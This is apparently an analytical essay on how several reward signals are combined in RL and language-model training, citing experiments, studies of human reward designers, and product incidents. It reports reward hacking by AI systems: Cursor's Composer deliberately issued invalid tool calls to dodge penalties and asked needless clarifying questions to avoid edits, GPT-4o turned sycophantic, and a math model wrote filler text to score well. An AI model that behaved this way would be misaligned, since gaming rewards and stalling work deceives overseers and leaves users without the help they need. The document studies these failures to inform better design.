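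Normalising each reward separately removes any information about importance that a designer expressed through the size of the rewards. If she gives 10 points for safety and 1 for style, both end up on the same scale. With GDPO, she can restore the priority by applying weights after normalisation, if she knows that she has to. MO-GRPO uses equal weights, which Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge can be a problem when one objective matters more, as with safety and style.

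Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model must call the right software functions in a required format. The reward for correctness ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for format was 0 or 1. They trained each model five times with each method.

| Model | Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
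| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The 0 per cent result is surprising, because removing the division makes the average update match the stated sum. The model still failed to earn an easy reward, so the problem is more likely to be in how it learned than in the objective. Liu and colleagues suggest that removing the division made training unstable. An exact objective therefore does not guarantee good results, although the same change did no such harm in the probability-prediction experiment.

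GDPO's advantage is less consistent in other groups' experiments. In *Two is better than one* (2026), which used two rewards and a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy stayed at its peak when each reward was normalised separately, but peaked early and then declined when the rewards were added together before normalisation. On four coding benchmarks, Hu and colleagues found that GDPO's average score was within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO's at three of the four model sizes, and 1.6 points higher at the largest, 7 billion parameters. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four attempts with GDPO and its variants, none of which beat a single reward that gave credit for other qualities only when the answer was correct. Two of these attempts are weak evidence about the objective, because one was unstable and the other ran out of memory.

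Hu and colleagues' own method, CorrGRPO, keeps a single divisor for the whole group, so the rewards still have the relative weights that the designer stated, and only the weight of each prompt changes. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so a reward with a large scale dominates GRPO's divisor. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale. With one reward, the divisor is 1, which brings the effective objective back to $p$.

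CorrGRPO's average score on the four benchmarks was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO's. Its results for program speed are harder to trust, because Hu and colleagues measured speed only on programs that passed every test, and before training the smallest model wrote such programs for about four of 228 problems.

### Rewards that depend on other rewards

All the methods so far start from a sum of rewards. Designers can also use a non-linear utility on purpose, for example by giving one reward only if another reaches a threshold. Liu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In the conditional version, only correct answers could receive the length reward.

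| Answer | Value under the sum | Value with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

The sum gives a short wrong answer the same value as a long correct one, which few users would accept. No weighted sum can produce the values in the last column, because being short would have to add 1 for correct answers and nothing for wrong ones.

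The next table gives results on AIME, a set of competition problems, for a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Correct | Longer than the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, sum | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the sum, both methods made the answers much shorter and less accurate. With the condition, GDPO made them shorter and more accurate than the untrained model's. If the user cares most about accuracy, the non-linear utility brought the model closer to what she wanted. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing final answers with known solutions, which is fairly direct. The condition was less useful with GRPO, where it raised accuracy on AIME but lowered it on three of the other four benchmarks and left it unchanged on the fourth.

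Liu and colleagues had first tried to prioritise accuracy by lowering the weight on length. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had almost no effect, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly made answers longer. They conclude that weights don't reliably set priorities when one objective is much easier than the other.

The scores in the table suggest a simpler explanation. The algorithm may have followed the weights correctly. GDPO's model is 2.3 points less accurate than the untrained model but stays within the length limit 85.4 points more often, so its weighted sum is higher whenever the weight on length is above about 0.03. All the weights tested were far above this. A user who would give up no accuracy for brevity needed a much smaller weight or a different kind of utility.

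### The minimum in place of the sum

Some developers score each step of the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, using a process reward model, a second network trained on human judgements of reasoning steps. An episode then has many rewards, so it matters again how they are combined. Standard algorithms add them up. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, use the lowest score instead, because one wrong step can ruin a solution.

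To implement this, they multiply each step's reward $r_i$ by a weight proportional to $e^{-r_i/T}$, with $T = 0.1$, then add up the weighted rewards as usual. A step that scores 0.5 gets less than 1 per cent of the weight of a step that scores 0, so the total is close to the minimum. The low reward counts against the worst step and those before it, but hardly at all against later steps.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both rules. Training with the sum collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average over five mathematics benchmarks was about 30, well below the untrained model's 39.5. The process reward model gave high scores to steps that planned a solution, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. Training with the minimum remained stable for more than 200 steps. Cheng and colleagues report an average score of 49.3, but the five scores they list average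 48.3, which is also the average for a model trained only on whether its final answers were correct.

Using the minimum did bring the model closer to the intended utility. Cheng and colleagues measured this by correct final answers, which the process rewards didn't include. But they tested the best version saved during training, and the model later got worse. At training step 270, the process rewards rose sharply while correctness fell, because the model had learned to write irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which scores each reasoning step without information about whether anything follows. The minimum also encourages such responses, because another reasoning step can lower it but never raise it.

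Adding correct answers for a tenth of the training problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3. Most of that gain came from the AMC23 benchmark, where the score rose from 60 to 82.5.

The experiment also doesn't show why the minimum helped. A model can increase a sum by writing more steps that score well, whereas a minimum stays within the range of a single reward. Cheng and colleagues mention this as one advantage of the minimum and better allocation of blame as another. Training on the average step reward would help to separate the two, because an average stays in the same range but still lets good steps make up for bad ones.

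### Saturating scores

In another experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained models to follow general instructions, using a learned score for quality and a reward for length. The length reward is highest when the answer is between 90 and 110 per cent as long as a reference answer, and lower outside that range. Unlike a saturating reward, which stops rising once an objective is good enough, it falls if the model overshoots the target.

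With GRPO and the Qwen model, quality rose from 5.55 to 5.81 while the length reward fell from 0.42 to 0.36. The saturating reward didn't keep length near its target, because gains in quality could make up for losses in the length reward when the two were added together. MO-GRPO ended with a quality of 5.51 and a length reward of 0.44, so it protected the length reward but barely changed the model. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying close to the original model as the right result when objectives conflict, but a user who wanted better answers might disagree. They measured success with the same two rewards they trained on, so we can't tell from these scores whether people would have liked the answers more.

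Applying the non-linear function to the combination avoids this kind of compensation. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules, replaces the average of several chemical properties with their geometric mean or a smooth minimum. It does this because a weighted sum can favour extremes over a balanced option, as in the earlier three-action example. A molecule with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3.

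Saturation can also remove differences that the user cares about. In rubric-based training, some designers replace the marker's yes or no with the probability it assigns to the answer meeting a criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that confident markers give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so these scores barely differ from yes-or-no scores.

### Rubrics with vetoes

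A standard rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how meeting easy criteria can make up for failing a critical one under this rule. Suppose a medical rubric gives 4 points for a correct dose and 1 point for each of six criteria on style and detail. An answer that meets only the dose criterion scores 0.4, while an answer that fails only that criterion scores 0.6.

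Designers have tried several kinds of veto to prevent this. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the whole reward is zero if an answer fails one essential criterion, only partly meets two, or breaks a formatting rule, for example by repeating itself in a loop. *V-Rubrics* (2026) cancels the credit for both the answer and the rubric if the marker confirms a listed mistake. The veto in *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric for safe behaviour by AI agents, is weaker because breaking a strict rule gives a penalty score to one part of the rubric, and high scores on other parts could still offset it.

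*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) deals with a related problem, where one criterion makes sense only if another is met. For example, an answer that clearly explains a wrong dose shouldn't earn full credit for the explanation. The method links such criteria in a graph and uses it to adjust their scores.

When Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama to translate into Chinese, they tested something like a veto by adding a very large penalty for writing in another language.

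| Training | Not in Chinese, no penalty | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Judge's preference, no penalty | Judge's preference, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the difference between the methods. The results were much closer to what a user would want, according to both an automatic language detector and GPT-4o mini. However, a fixed penalty is a term with a very large weight in a weighted sum. The original reward had left out the requirement to write in Chinese, and adding it solved most of the problem without a truly non-linear utility. This worked partly because software can recognise Chinese reliably, and a veto on harmful advice would similarly depend on a marker that can recognise harmful advice.

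*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum of points with a statistical model that treats the marks as evidence of an answer's overall quality, much as some examinations estimate ability. Using Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, the method met rubric criteria at a rate 1.7 points higher than GRPO. The method may still be close to a weighted sum, because in a model of this kind the marks affect the estimate of quality only through a weighted sum, with larger weights on criteria that distinguish good answers from bad ones more sharply. The evaluation also uses rubric criteria, so an answer that exploits the marker could score well on it.

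Vetoes can make learning harder with GRPO. If all eight answers to a prompt are vetoed, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If only one passes, its advantage is $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$ whether its reward is 0.4 or 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. GRPO therefore reinforces a barely acceptable answer as strongly as a perfect one. A designer who wants the rubric to distinguish between them has to use larger groups, drop the division or start with a model that already passes fairly often.

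### From small models to commercial ones

The models named in these experiments have between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, and in most cases the researchers were testing their own method. A larger model might meet format and length rules so easily that these conflicts disappear, or it might learn to exploit a rubric in ways that a small model would not. Correct mathematics answers and code that passes its tests are fairly good measures of what users want, though they don't cover clarity or maintainability. Scores from another language model are weaker evidence, and Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human evaluation.

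AI companies publish little about how they combine rewards in their most capable models. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model, as combining correctness checks, learned reward models and a length reward with an explicit weight. Liu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped the division by the standard deviation. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) finds that most research studies still turn several rewards into one number. Some use fixed weights, some adjust the weights during training to satisfy a constraint, and some concentrate on the objective furthest from its target. Without similar details for commercial models, outsiders can't tell whether the distortions measured here affect those models or whether developers have already corrected for them.

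## Studies of people who design reward functions

In the experiments so far, researchers supplied the utility function and tested how well an algorithm optimised it. Even a perfect optimiser fails the user if she stated her utility wrongly. Two related studies examine how often that happens. In one, researchers watched people write rewards for a small task, and in the other, researchers checked rewards from published research on self-driving cars.

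### Writing rewards for a hungry agent

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, first surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners. Twenty-two said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, which means writing a reward, training an agent, and adjusting the reward until the agent behaves well. The survey shows that the practice is common, but not whether it is harmful.

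The researchers watched 30 people from four US universities design a reward. Most were graduate students, but seven were undergraduates, because anyone who had passed a course on reinforcement learning counted as an expert. In the task, food is in one corner of a grid and water is in another. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and is hungry whenever it didn't eat at the last step. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

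Participants had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards:

| State | Reward that states the goal exactly | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Every available algorithm could learn from the exact reward, but 97 per cent of participants added hints, such as a bonus for not being thirsty.

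For each submitted reward, Booth and colleagues computed a nearly optimal policy and checked whether it avoided hunger as effectively as the best policy for the real goal. Twenty-five of the 30 rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were as far apart as possible, so 53 per cent of participants had stated the wrong task for at least some layouts. Participants trained only a few agents, each in a random layout, so some may never have seen their reward fail. Alice had the same problem when she left lava out of her robot's reward.

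The participant in the table reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. But if the food is nine steps from the water, the agent reaches the food without becoming thirsty only 39 per cent of the time, and it loses 1 for every step on the way back when it is both hungry and thirsty. By a rough calculation, travelling back and forth earns slightly less than 0 a step on average, while staying at the water and drinking earns 0.3 on most steps. The best policy for this reward is therefore to keep drinking and never eat.

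Booth and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to people judging how good each state is by itself. Eighty-three per cent of participants did this, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up or that the agent might visit some states more often than others. One participant explained aloud why it was a mistake to give a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, yet the reward function reported for that participant gives that state 0.5. People made these errors even though the real goal was a simple count of steps, which did not require them to express anything non-linear.

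### Did participants tune the reward to one algorithm?

Booth and colleagues also report that some participants overfitted their reward, meaning that they tuned it to one algorithm or its settings at the expense of others. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 68 per cent did this. The researchers trained three standard algorithms on every reward these people had tried. They counted a person as overfitting if, with any of the algorithms, an earlier reward gave at least 20,000 more steps without hunger than the final one over 5,000 episodes.

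That is a difference of only 4 steps in each 200-step episode. With three algorithms and about four rewards per person, some participants could have met this condition by chance. The test also left out the algorithm settings participants had chosen. It shows that 15 of the 22 people passed over a reward that would have worked better in some other setting, but not that tuning was the reason.

Some of the differences were too large to be noise, however. With the algorithm DDQN, one participant's earlier reward produced about 138,000 steps without hunger, and their final reward produced about 1,000. In a separate experiment without participants, another reward produced about 232,000 such steps with DDQN but 107 with another algorithm, A2C. A reward can therefore specify the task correctly and still be almost useless for training a particular algorithm. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the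 reward twice, once to specify the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. Researchers could then change the second version without changing what counts as success.

### The crash rate that a reward implies

A designer can rank every outcome correctly and still choose the wrong reward values. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives an example in which a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. The order is right, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4 per trip, more than a parked car. A user who would rather leave the car parked than accept that risk needs a much larger crash penalty.

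Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, looked for such errors in 19 papers on self-driving cars. They examined ten of them closely and wrote to their authors for missing details. Failing any of the first five checks below indicates a flaw in the reward, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

| What the check looks for | Result |
|---|---|
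| Hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers gave hints, and none of the 8 of these that Knox and colleagues examined closely discussed such a guarantee |
| Outcomes in the wrong order | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash halfway through a trip above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 rewards |
| Loopholes that an agent can learn | No catastrophic cases, but one car always tried to stay in the centre of the track |
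| Missing objectives | All 10 rewards |
| Objectives counted twice | No count given |
| Design by trial and error | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

The rewards that fail the second check mostly give points for progress and penalise crashes too lightly. The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 point per metre, so a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route gets about 501 points, while a parked car gets 0. One of the seven rewards that failed was for a racing game, where crashes hurt nobody.

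For the third check, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would score higher. One of their cases is a reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for turning at a junction. The car earns 1 for completing the turn, loses 10 for a collision, and loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful turn takes 4 seconds, and that a parked car waits until the 20-second limit. A success then earns $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, a crash halfway earns $-10 - 0.1 = -10.1$, and staying parked earns $-1$. If $p$ is the probability of success, driving and staying parked score the same when

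$$-1 = 0.8p - 10.1(1-p),$$

which gives $p \approx 0.835$. Driving therefore scores higher unless the car crashes on at least one turn in six. The turn is about 20 metres long, so this amounts to one collision every 0.11 kilometres. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

The penalty for waiting contributes to this result. Without it, the break-even rate would be about one crash in 14 turns. To lower the break-even rate to one in a million while keeping that penalty, the designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 1.8 million. Even that could fail if the training code clips rewards, a pitfall Knox lists, because clipping to between −1 and 1 would reduce the collision penalty to 1.

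A designer might deliberately choose a small collision penalty, because an agent that drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty is huge. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The small penalty then helps the agent learn, but doesn't define the task.

The calculation ignores discounting, which nearly all the papers used. Discounting by 0.99 at every step changes the break-even rate at the junction to about one crash in eight turns, which is still far too high. More importantly, the checks cover what the designers wrote, not how the trained cars drove. They show that the stated utilities were wrong, but not whether a trained car crashes because of its reward or because it hasn't learned to drive.

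### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Many of the faulty hints reward a means to the goal, such as drinking or staying in the centre of the lane. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how small such a reward can be and still do serious damage. Their example has three states:

- In the common state, the agent earns 0. It can stay, or try to move on to the means, which works with probability $\varepsilon$.
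- At the means, it earns −1 a step. It can stay or move on to the end.
- At the end, it earns $M$ and then returns to the common state.

Let $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It therefore earns $(0 - 1 + 100)/102 \approx 0.97$ per step, the best possible average. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the means a reward of 5 instead of −1.

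| Policy | True reward per step | Stated reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always try to move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the means and stay there | −1 | 5 |

The best policy for the stated reward is now the worst one for the user. The reward for the end is still 20 times the reward for the means, but the agent can reach the end only about once in 102 steps and can stay at the means forever. With these numbers, any reward above 0.99 for the means has the same effect.

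Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about this example, for rewards that mix each state's true reward with its value, which is how much future reward it leads to. However small the share of value in the mixture, the agent will stay at the means if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. In the numerical example, a share of about 2 per cent is sufficient.

Designers can make this mistake without writing a reward by hand. In a common method of reward learning, people compare short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes they choose the clip with more reward. But people also consider what a clip will lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward if people choose this way between single steps and the comparisons link all the states. In their example, the agent then stays at the means for almost any $M$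 above 1 when $\varepsilon$ is small.

Marklund and colleagues point to an agent that learned the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from such a reward. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. It earns nothing more from a patient who is cured and leaves, so it might never ask patients to resist for longer than a minute.

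The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of a mixture is probably too strict for real rewards. It also assumes an agent that runs forever. With a known deadline, the agent would wait at the means and move to the end at the last moment, so the user would at least get the 100 once. A designer can also avoid the problem by rewarding changes in value, as in the reward shaping described earlier. Staying at the means then earns no bonus, because the value doesn't change.

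### Leaving an objective out

A designer can also omit something the user cares about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a user whose utility depends on several attributes of the world, with limited resources to provide them. The stated utility includes only some of these attributes, and the agent increases that stated utility for as long as it can.

In their example, a company that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Its utility is the sum of the four levels, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the company rewards the agent only for the first two because they are easier to measure. As the agent shifts resources to these, the total can rise to 20, with all four levels at 5.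 But the agent continues until the first two are at about 7.1 each and the others are at 0, the lowest level possible. The total is then 14.1, so the company would have been better off without the agent.

The loss can be much larger if the omitted attributes can fall further. Suppose there are two attributes with $x + y \le 10$, and the true utility is $(1 - e^{-x}) + (1 - e^{-y})$, which has diminishing returns. An even split is worth 1.99. If the stated utility includes only $x$, the agent reduces $y$ as far as possible to raise $x$. The true utility falls to about 1 if $y$ can go no lower than 0, and to about −146 if $y$ can fall to −5, which lets the agent raise $x$ to 15.

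Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit under two main conditions. A large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or bad for the user, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns or rising costs can satisfy the first condition. If the true utility in the two-attribute example were $x + y$, every way of dividing the resources would be worth 10, and leaving out $y$ would do no harm. The curvature of the user's true utility can therefore make an otherwise harmless omission disastrous, even if the algorithm optimises the stated utility exactly.

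The theorem also assumes that the stated utility always increases with each attribute it includes. A cap on $x$, such as no credit beyond 5, would break that assumption. Once the agent had 5 of $x$, it would gain nothing by taking more from $y$, though it still could.

Later experiments found that this decline can be sudden. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports that when agents became capable enough, their behaviour sometimes changed abruptly and the true reward fell sharply. A designer who tested only a weaker agent would have had little warning.

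One remedy is to keep the unstated attributes constant, but that is difficult if nobody has listed them. Another is to revise the stated utility as the world changes. In the content example, revenue and engagement were the right priorities at the start, when they were scarce, but not after all four levels reached 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can guarantee improvement if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the user to react. The user must also know how much each attribute currently matters to her. That may be hard for the company, which left out well-being because it was difficult to measure.

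### Are non-linear utilities harder to state than weights?

Even the weights in a weighted sum are hard to state. Knox and colleagues point out that breaking traffic laws can lead to fines, lost time or even prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another. All eight groups of authors who described their design process wrote a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or the objectives until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every objective in money instead. For small risks of death, designers could use official figures such as the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million per statistical life. They would need similar figures for comfort and every other objective, perhaps based on what people would pay.

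A weighted sum can also be the wrong form. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always stops halfway to the destination with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Both cover half the journey on average, but they prefer the second. No weight on progress can express that preference, and neither can any SER utility of progress, because both depend only on average progress. An ESR utility can express it by giving 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, which makes the first service worth 0 and the second 0.5.

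To state a non-linear utility, a user has to choose its shape and say whether it applies to each step or to the whole episode. Most participants in Booth and colleagues' study thought about single moments, even though the algorithm added rewards up. People might therefore also set a minimum for every step when they care about the whole episode. This is a guess, because nobody in the study had to state a non-linear utility.

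Some non-linear utilities may be easier to state than weights, because they match how people already describe what they want. A regulator can say "at most one crash in a million turns" and check whether a car complies. The equivalent penalty of 1.8 million is much less obvious, and it changes if the designer alters the time limit or the reward for arriving. In the language-model experiment of Liu and colleagues, giving credit for brevity only to correct answers was simpler than finding a weight small enough to protect accuracy. But smooth curves can be hard to get right. The S-shaped utility in the toxic-exposure problem gave a high score to schedules that sacrificed one worker, which is probably not what most employers mean by safety.

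Neither Booth's study nor Knox's compares weights with other ways of stating a trade-off. Both concern rewards that people designed by hand, so neither shows whether language models make fewer mistakes when writing reward code. Researchers could give the hungry-agent task to a language model and check its reward in every layout, as Booth and colleagues did with people's rewards. To compare forms of utility, they could give several groups the same description of what a user wants, and ask one group for weights, another for thresholds and a third for choices between outcomes. They could then compute the best policy for each answer and measure how much of the user's utility it loses.

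## Records from deployed products that combine several signals

Companies rarely publish the reward functions behind their products, but they sometimes explain which signals they combined after a public problem with a product. Leaked documents occasionally reveal more. These records show what happened to real users, which experiments in small simulated tasks cannot show.

### A chatbot rewarded for being liked

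On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the model told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's fullest account of the sycophancy in its April update. OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, including for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, and that users like. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had kept the model from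 flattering people too much. It doesn't disclose what the primary reward measured, what the weights were, or whether it simply added the rewards up.

Adding a reward can weaken the influence of an existing one even if the existing reward's weight stays the same. Suppose a flattering answer loses 0.3 on the primary reward and gains 0.5 on user feedback. Training on the primary reward alone discourages flattery, but training on the sum encourages it because the total rises by 0.2. Under Ichihara and colleagues' formula, adding an uncorrelated reward with the same variance reduces the primary reward's correlation with the update from 1 to about 0.71.

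OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. That response was weak evidence because the trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward. The trial could show that training had made the model more likeable, but not that likeability was the wrong thing to increase.

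By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when its metrics look good.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*. Like OpenAI, they attribute the problem mainly to its teams giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But their account differs on what OpenAI knew beforehand. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

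They also report that the restored version, from late March, was one of those that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called too sycophantic. OpenAI introduced the thumbs reward only in April, so that reward can't explain the March version's sycophancy, though it probably made the existing problem worse.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, mentions neither the added reward nor the testers' doubts. It attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Part of the problem is when that feedback is given. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, but someone can enjoy every flattering answer in a month and be worse off at the end of it. Giving these ratings less weight would reduce this harm, but the reward would still not measure it. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

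Users also disagree about how warm a chatbot should be. Fortune (2026) describes a small group who begged Altman not to shut down GPT-4o, and reports that newer models let each user choose a tone. No single weight on warmth would have satisfied both this group and the users who complained in April.

### Emoji in Facebook's news feed

Much more is known about the weights in Facebook's news feed, because a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave internal documents to US regulators and Congress (The Hill, *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*). The feed predicts how people will respond to each post, multiplies the predictions by weights that staff have chosen, and sorts posts by the total. This is a ranking formula over predicted engagement, not reinforcement learning, so the emoji episode is evidence only about how people choose weights, and not about whether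 a learning method optimises them faithfully.

*Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes how Facebook changed the weights on emoji reactions while keeping the weight of a like at 1.

| Period | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Early change in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook gave emoji reactions a high weight because posts that attracted them tended to keep people engaged. One employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed lower weights that year, but Facebook did not adopt them worldwide until 2020.

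After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook did not change. If the company's only mistake had been to value activity too highly compared with quality, correcting it should have reduced activity. The angry reaction was probably a poor indicator of what kept people active. But Merrill and Oremus don't explain how the data scientists isolated the effect, and Facebook changed other weights in the same period. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes.

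Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the newspaper's emphasis on anger, because all five new emoji had the same weight. The totals support this objection. In a typical week, users clicked "angry" 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points per emoji and one per like, anger would have contributed about 2 billion points, love 55 billion and likes 63 billion. Anger's effect must have been concentrated on the posts that attracted most of it.

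*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a 2018 overhaul of Facebook's formula to favour "meaningful social interactions". A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. Facebook wanted to strengthen ties between friends and to reverse a fall in commenting. The overhaul slowed that fall, but many users said in surveys that their feeds had got worse.

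Publishers and politicians also adapted to the formula. One Polish party estimated that the new weights had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Nobody could have predicted this by applying the new weights to old posts, because the weights changed what people wrote.

Facebook's staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of resharing. Early tests on civic and health posts had reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics. But its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would not extend it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction score. This is close to a lexicographic preference with some slack, in which quality is improved only if doing so barely reduces engagement. The weights may therefore have matched the company's intended utility better than what its users wanted.

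A separate flaw was in the form of the formula, which set no upper limit on a post's score. When Facebook judged a post harmful, it could halve the post's score. An average post scored a few hundred, so halving pushed most harmful posts far down the feed. But a few scores reached a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top. Capping scores before halving them would have prevented this. Dividing every weight by ten would not have helped, because the order of the posts would have stayed the same.

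### Disclosures in 2026

The company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on how customers respond to its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, an undated post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two failures of this training. AI Beat discussed the post in *The agent learns to dodge* in March 2026.

In the first failure, Composer deliberately made invalid requests to software tools when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid requests, so they never received a negative reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task receives 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. If 20 per cent of attempts succeed, the average reward is −0.6, while a discarded attempt receives no penalty. The filter would therefore change the effective objective even if every reward were correct. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid requests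 as failures.

In the second failure, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues blame a quirk in the reward function that meant "the incentive never reverses". They noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward function to stop the decline in edits.

They don't publish that function, but a simple one would produce this behaviour. If a rejected edit earns −1, and an accepted edit and a question both earn 0, asking is never worse than editing, however confident the model is. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 would not change this. Keeping the penalty at 1 and giving accepted edits a reward of 1 would, because editing would then have a higher expected reward than asking whenever the chance of acceptance was above one half.

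Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving. That is plausible for a coding assistant that stops writing code, but less so for flattery, which the users in OpenAI's trial liked.

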